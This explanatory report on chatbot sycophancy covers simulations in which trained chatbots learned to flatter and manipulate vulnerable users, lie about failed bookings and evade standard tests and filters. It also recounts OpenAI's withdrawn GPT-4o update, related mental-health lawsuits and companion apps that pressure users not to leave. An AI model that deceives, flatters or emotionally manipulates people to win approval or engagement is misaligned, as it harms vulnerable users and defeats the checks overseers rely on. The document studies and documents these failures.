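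Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the experiments are unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't usually reward the chatbot for it. The therapy setting was also unrealistic because every user liked being encouraged, whereas many real people who ask for help with a gambling problem would be appalled.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

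The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest had profiles describing them as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while treating everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages.

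An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that 98% of users rate an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.2, while the other 2% rate the honest reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. The average ratings are then:

Honest to everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

Flattering to everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214

Flattering only to the 2%: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

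Flattering everyone would lower ratings sharply, but flattering only the vulnerable users gives the highest average of the three options, so training that maximises the average favours targeting them. A developer watching the average would see it rise by 0.012, which looks like a minor improvement, even though the vulnerable users now get a completely different chatbot. A chatbot that can tell users apart can raise the average this way even when few users are vulnerable, whereas one that cannot would raise it through flattery only if more than half were.

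The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users even without the word "gullible" in their profiles. When the researchers replaced it with a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, the chatbot learned to target them even faster. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made many mistakes, encouraging harm in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. It also struggled when it had only one message with subtle hints. But in general, any detail that correlates with how a person rates replies can serve as a cue.

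### Why tests and filters fell short

The researchers gave the trained chatbots standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the chatbot answers quiz questions for which the user suggests a right or wrong answer. In another, it gives feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution that the user claims to like or to have written. The toxicity test checks whether the chatbot completes a sentence with offensive text. Scores often did not change after training, even when every simulated user had been vulnerable. In the version with 2% vulnerable users, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

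These tests contain no gambling pharmacist and no profile of a gullible user, so little in them would trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, although nobody planted this one deliberately. Harmful behaviour also appeared outside the situations used in training. A chatbot trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings, so the tests missed the problem partly because they were designed to measure something else.

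They first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. The therapy chatbot remained about as harmful, even with these examples making up to three-quarters of the data. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and remove those it judged harmful. This filter helped more, but unevenly, and none of its four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of booking. GPT-4o-mini could see the failed bookings and had instructions to count hiding an error as deception, but it still missed much of this behavior. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases,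 but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from the borderline conversations that remained.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read it would have found some openly manipulative passages, but also much apparent concern for the user.

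The experiment did not include real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. The paper cites a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. The raters were annotators working on low-stakes questions. Evidence about ordinary users comes from a company that selected its chatbot's replies based on how those users behaved.

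### Chai's trial with real users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its bots more engaging. The company first trained an open model with 6 billion weights on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. It then trained a smaller reward model on records of users' behaviour to predict whether a reply would keep the conversation going, or whether the user would press the button for a different answer. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. Gao and colleagues studied this method, called best-of-n selection. The selection did not change the chatbot's own weights.

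In A/B tests, this selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A separate 30-day test compared three targets for the reward model, with these gains over a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

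The target that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that long sessions are a poor guide to what people value, although people can also regret returning out of habit. Using explicit approval as the target, by choosing replies likely to earn the top rating of four stars, had no clear effect on conversation length, perhaps because 84% of ratings were already four stars.

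The trial by Irvine and colleagues shows how easily a company can raise a chatbot's engagement, with a weak model and without retraining the chatbot. They did not measure honesty, flattery or harm, so the trial cannot show what the winning replies had in common. They hoped to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on each new batch of conversations, which is close to the cycle that Williams and colleagues later simulated.

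### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A chatbot can also learn from the approval of people other than its users. A shop might, for example, train one on the advertisements that sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two open models of about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the writing models on the winning versions, and in one variant also on the reasons the audience gave.

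The trained models beat their untrained versions slightly more than half the time, with 57.5% as the best result. Another model checked the texts for false or harmful content, which became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models writing them had been instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular. Some of the falsehoods were minor, such as a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news story was at least 78.

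The study's results only loosely support the trade of honesty for success that its title suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise from Qwen. In the sales task, Qwen made more false claims about products after training but sold hardly any more of them. The study tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

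El and Zou's result is still relevant to the choice between deployment-led and research-led development, because the shop or the campaign would do the training. Anyone can download an open model and train it to win customers, no matter how cautiously its original developer released it.

### What flattering advice does to people

These simulations are based on the assumption that people reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared the responses of 11 existing models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with those of people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that the writers of these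 posts had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared flattering and critical replies. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who got the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

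Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

The chatbots in these experiments either approved or disapproved of what the person had done, and none was neutral. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of being told off. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single session. Chai has data on whether people returned, but not on whether flattery was the reason, and no study has yet measured both.

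The effects were much the same across ages, personalities and attitudes, which suggests that susceptibility may not be limited to a vulnerable 2%. If most people reward a little flattery, a chatbot trained on their approval would mildly flatter everyone instead of targeting a few users. Standard tests should catch general flattery more easily than targeted manipulation.

### Sycophancy before user feedback

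Chatbots were flattering people before user ratings became an attractive source of training data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants trained on human feedback, which usually comes from paid annotators. They also found, in existing preference data, that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices usually preferred a true reply to a well-written flattering one, but not always.

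Some of the sycophancy may arise in pre-training, before people rate any of the model's responses. In 2022 Perez and others reported that large pre-trained models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that training on human ratings neither added to this nor removed it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a writer called nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found almost no sycophancy.

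Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the source of sycophancy in three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Training on preferences then increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test that includes personal advice, the largest increase came during the imitation stage, when sycophancy rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the developers who choose the example answers.

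OLMo 3, one of the three models, also became more sycophantic during a training stage that didn't use preferences. Preference training had raised its agreement with users' opinions by only two points, but reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check then raised it from 82% to 94%. This result comes from one model on one test, and Tülu 3, the only other model of the three to go through such a stage, barely changed.

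Yao and colleagues think researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they are measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the question, and more if the claim came from a professor than from somebody unreliable. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. The distinction doesn't reconcile all the results. When Yang and colleagues tested whether models give in to objections, the base models gave in most, possibly because they aren't built for conversation and researchers have to improvise a way to argue with them.

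Ratings can increase sycophancy even if they don't create it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when flattering replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies the model already gives. Which flattering replies are available depends on earlier training, but raters determine whether they score well. Sharma and colleagues had similarly written of their own results that human feedback plays a role, but that other factors seem to as well.

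### What deployment adds

Sycophancy therefore does not start with deployment, but deployment may make it worse, because users differ from paid raters in ways that affect which responses are rewarded.

Unlike annotators, users have something at stake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies to their own questions, with two collections from annotators. Overall, Arena users' preference for agreement was modest and fell between those of the two annotator groups. But when somebody made an unjustified moral claim, such as wrongly judging who was to blame in a quarrel, the reply Arena users preferred was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points, compared with +3.4 and −2.3 in the annotator collections. When more was at stake in the claim,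 Arena users' preference for agreement grew, while it shrank in one annotator collection and stayed near zero in the other. The collections contain different questions and replies, so differences between the raters may not explain all of this, but it is what one would expect if people enjoy hearing that they were right and annotators don't much care.

A chatbot can also have more information about its users than about annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With access to a user's name, history and saved memories, it can learn to target particular users. Such details affect replies even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed about 7 percentage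 points more often.

The chatbots that learned to target gullible users never interacted with real users, so a research laboratory could get the same result by training on simulated approval, without releasing anything. A company could also release a chatbot every week without ever training on what users like. These experiments therefore favour the training signal over release as the explanation. Release matters because it provides that signal in huge quantities at no cost, along with personal details that make the signal easier to exploit.

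None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would train two copies of one model on the same questions, with paid annotators rating one copy's replies and the people who asked the questions rating the other's. OpenAI did something less controlled in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a GPT-4o update.

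## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI kept adjusting its personality afterwards. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When somebody asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI found that the model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

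OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it published the longer one, which covered the training and the checks before launch.

### What changed in training

The update combined the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. A thumbs-down, for instance, usually means something went wrong, though ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

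A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 |
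| 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight of user approval, the honest reply still scores higher after either one alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. The primary signal gives the same scores as before, but they count for less.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. The company also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

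User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes a method that staff called LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. The article also reports that some staff warned that overusing this feedback could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on it for later updates because GPT-4o was so popular.

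### The checks before launch

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Staff called the winning version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

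In the offline tests, a model answered fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and on personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

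The safety tests could block a launch. They were mostly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and for bad answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track its progress over time. A model could pass all these tests and still praise an ordinary person's terrible plan.

In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the remaining versions. They preferred HH's replies and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has said only that these users seemed to like the model.

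Finally, experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some thought the model felt slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise users extravagantly. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's own experts had identified the problem before the launch, and the company understated their warning.

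HH had scored well and users liked it, but a few expert testers had doubts. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and admitted a week later that this was the wrong call. The decision was understandable, since the testers' doubts rested on subjective impressions and a company that acted on every doubt would release very little. But the A/B test was poor evidence of whether the model was too flattering. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it for user approval, so a more flattering model would do well both times. Only the expert testers were judging its manner by a different standard.

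### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Complaints about flattery started immediately, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

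That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt instead, though it later admitted that this has less effect than changing the training. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August.

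### Crises during conversations with ChatGPT

Signs of a deeper problem appeared before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

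Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. Others came to believe that they could talk to spirits or had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

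In these cases, people using ChatGPT came to serious harm, and in some the chatbot's replies were plainly dangerous. The cases do not show how many of the crises would have happened without it. Among 800 million weekly users, some would fall ill even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's health, and the cases that reporters found have no comparison group. Schechner and colleagues report that some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen such illness by telling people what they want to hear. Others, including OpenAI, say it is unsettled how much the chatbot is to blame.

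In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had looked for a connection between ChatGPT use and people's mental and social wellbeing. They analysed a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked another 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, but unhappy people may also have used ChatGPT more.

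The April update also cannot explain most of the harm, because HH was in general use for only a few days, while many people's troubles developed over weeks or months. If flattery played a part, most of it came from the versions OpenAI used before and after HH.

Lawyers are now arguing about causation in court. On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought 12 lawsuits together. The plaintiffs in the original eight allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it, through features including its memory, human manner and "heightened sycophancy". The order decided only that one court should manage the cases. In August a judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

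A federal judge has also refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. None of these rulings settles whether ChatGPT caused the harm. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

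### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI later tried to measure how many of its users show signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the last column applies them to 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
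| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when the target is rare. If one person in 10,000 has an illness and a test wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people, it will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The system also misses some people, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

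The estimates can't show how much harm GPT-4o did, because they include people who were unwell before they used ChatGPT and date from after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. They do give an idea of how many vulnerable people are exposed when OpenAI changes the chatbot's personality. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the group at risk may be much larger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That is well above the 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

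### New launch rules and a less flattering model

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce small updates too. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It kept training on users' ratings, but told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training to keep the ratings from having too much influence.

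OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal, according to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

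*GPT-5s Are Alive*, an online commentary, welcomes the improvement on this measure but argues that training for a low score could eventually teach a model to flatter people in ways they do not notice. Reducing flattery did not make GPT-5 reliable with people in crisis. OpenAI's automated graders judged that the August version behaved as intended in 27% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

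### The pull of user signals

Many users missed the flattery and complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange that spring, to put more resources into fixing sycophancy.

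In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and paused side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks so that staff could improve ChatGPT. In his memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and gave a top position on LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve.

Schechner and colleagues describe the memo as Altman taking a side in a long-running dispute. Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work, and Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers prioritized the most advanced technology, including reasoning models, which work through a hard question before answering but are often too slow for jobs like drafting an email. The dispute was mainly about priorities, but Altman's decision also meant relying more on the kind of training data that some staff had earlier warned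 about.

Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this data and could enjoy the benefits. One person who worked on the model recalled that user signals produced a "wow" increase in daily users. A spokeswoman denied any conflict between research and popularity, and said the company balances users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Despite the push for growth, ChatGPT still missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

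### GPT-4o's retirement and more recent tests

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That may be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The percentage understates the model's appeal, because only paying customers could choose it and most of ChatGPT's users don't pay.

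Some of those who remained protested fiercely, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman. A few tried to build copies of the model through OpenAI's developer service. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot might help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. By then newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so users could choose some of what they missed. Offering this choice is a more honest way to please users than secretly training a model to flatter everyone, although people who are losing touch with reality may be the least able to choose well.

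OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, lists no sycophancy test in its table of contents, but it does list tests that use long simulated conversations with users in distress. The score is the share of replies that stay within OpenAI's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the previous default model, and 0.981 on mental health, compared with 0.991. Both differences could be due to chance. On self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop.

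OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies on any of these subjects. It said it would investigate why the results differed. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from users than to a warning from another check. This time the trials looked for the harm in question, whereas the 2025 test had measured whether people liked the model. The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests of how it treats users under 18, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

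### Engagement or a missing test?

One explanation for the April failure is that OpenAI wanted engagement too much. By then its product team considered the share of users who returned daily or weekly an important measure, and HH did well on it. In 2020, OpenAI staff had already argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot companions, after seeing how dependent some users became. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The October and December memos suggest that OpenAI remained under pressure to attract users.

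However, OpenAI does not seem to have cared only about engagement. After a single weekend, it withdrew HH, the version that brought people back most often, and it trained GPT-5 to flatter people less.

The other explanation is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, and that public release exposed the gap, letting the company fix it within days. This is how iterative deployment should work, and it fits the story of HH well. A bad sycophancy score would have given managers a number to weigh against the A/B results, and they might have listened to the testers. But a missing test doesn't explain why engineers continued to rely on user signals after colleagues had warned them.

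Releasing the update also exposed only part of the problem. Absurd praise for a cereal cafe was easy to spot and funny to share, so OpenAI heard about it within hours. Long private conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged somebody's delusions attracted much less attention, and many became known only through complaints, lawsuits and news reports. HH fits the expectation that deployment-led failures will be visible and quickly reversed, but the milder flattery that continued for months fits it much less well.

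A missing test therefore best explains how HH reached users, while the pursuit of engagement helps explain why the testers' doubts had so little influence. Neither fully explains why OpenAI went back to GG even though its chief executive had called recent updates too flattering. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding. The desire for a more capable model, which people usually associate with research-led development, helped prolong a failure that began with users' approval.

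## Character.AI and Grok: companion chatbots and fast release

OpenAI built ChatGPT as an assistant, and some people's attachment to it was a by-product. Makers of companion apps aim for attachment, offering a friend, partner or fictional character who answers at any hour. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, got into trouble over teenagers who became attached to its characters. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, added companions in 2025, but its worst failures were its posts and the images it made for users. Comparing the two products helps separate the harm of pursuing engagement from the harm of releasing a product with few checks.

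### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have written. Two former Google engineers founded the company, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to grow when people stay longer. But each conversation also adds to computing costs, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, so a heavy user who paid nothing could increase the company's losses.

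In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar suits. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, settled Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, according to ABC17 News. Social media companies were about to go to trial over similar claims (Miller, 2026, *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*), and Meta and YouTube later lost in Los Angeles.

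Because the cases were settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. A trial might also have shown whether Character.AI trained its models to prolong conversations, which would help determine whether the failure came from optimizing a measured objective or from something else. Even without internal documents, it is clear that Character.AI chose to accept American users from the age of 13 and let them talk, with no time limit, to characters written by strangers.

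Character.AI gave teenagers a more restricted model in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it did so that November, after a transition in which it limited them to two hours of chat a day. They could still use the app to make things such as stories and videos. Ending open-ended chat suggests that the company no longer trusted filtering individual replies to make these conversations safe for teenagers, although the lawsuits and pressure from regulators may have been reason enough.

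### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A user who wants to leave and a company that wants longer sessions have opposed interests. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, therefore studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

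On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot pleaded, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described its character physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics.

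The researchers take Flourish's clean record as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. But Flourish is only one app, and the audit could not show why the others behaved as they did. Their developers might have instructed the chatbots to be clingy or trained them to prolong sessions, or the models might have been playing possessive characters. Chai's result casts doubt on the view that optimising engagement is enough to produce these tactics. Chai had tested ways of choosing replies that keep people talking, yet its chatbots used pressure least often among the commercial apps. The company may have changed its methods after it published that trial in 2023.

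The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says she exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
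| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Protests that she never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Says there is one more thing she wants to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |

Promising one more thing produced about 16 times as many messages as the polite goodbye. People who received this promise were more curious, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a repeat with another 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one told Jessie she had been "more than enough".

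In a last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the begging and 74 after the arm-grabbing. After the promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. A developer that compared session lengths in an A/B test and also watched for cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep that tactic.

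Even the most effective tactic kept participants talking for less than two extra minutes, and the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had only just met. In the three sets of records the researchers checked, people said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. But they did so more often in longer conversations, so the heaviest users would encounter these tactics most.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

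Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that it had built "a large and engaged user base", but blamed its lack of cash on high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Koebler reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Engagement alone evidently didn't make Character.AI profitable, so it is a poor example of a company profiting from its users' dependence.

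In December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs would buy the platform for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Disney, which had once demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The new owner would receive adult users' accounts and chat histories so that the service could continue, but not those of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, D.C., had asked for nine conditions to protect users' data, but the draft sale contract included none of them, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The court could still add such conditions.

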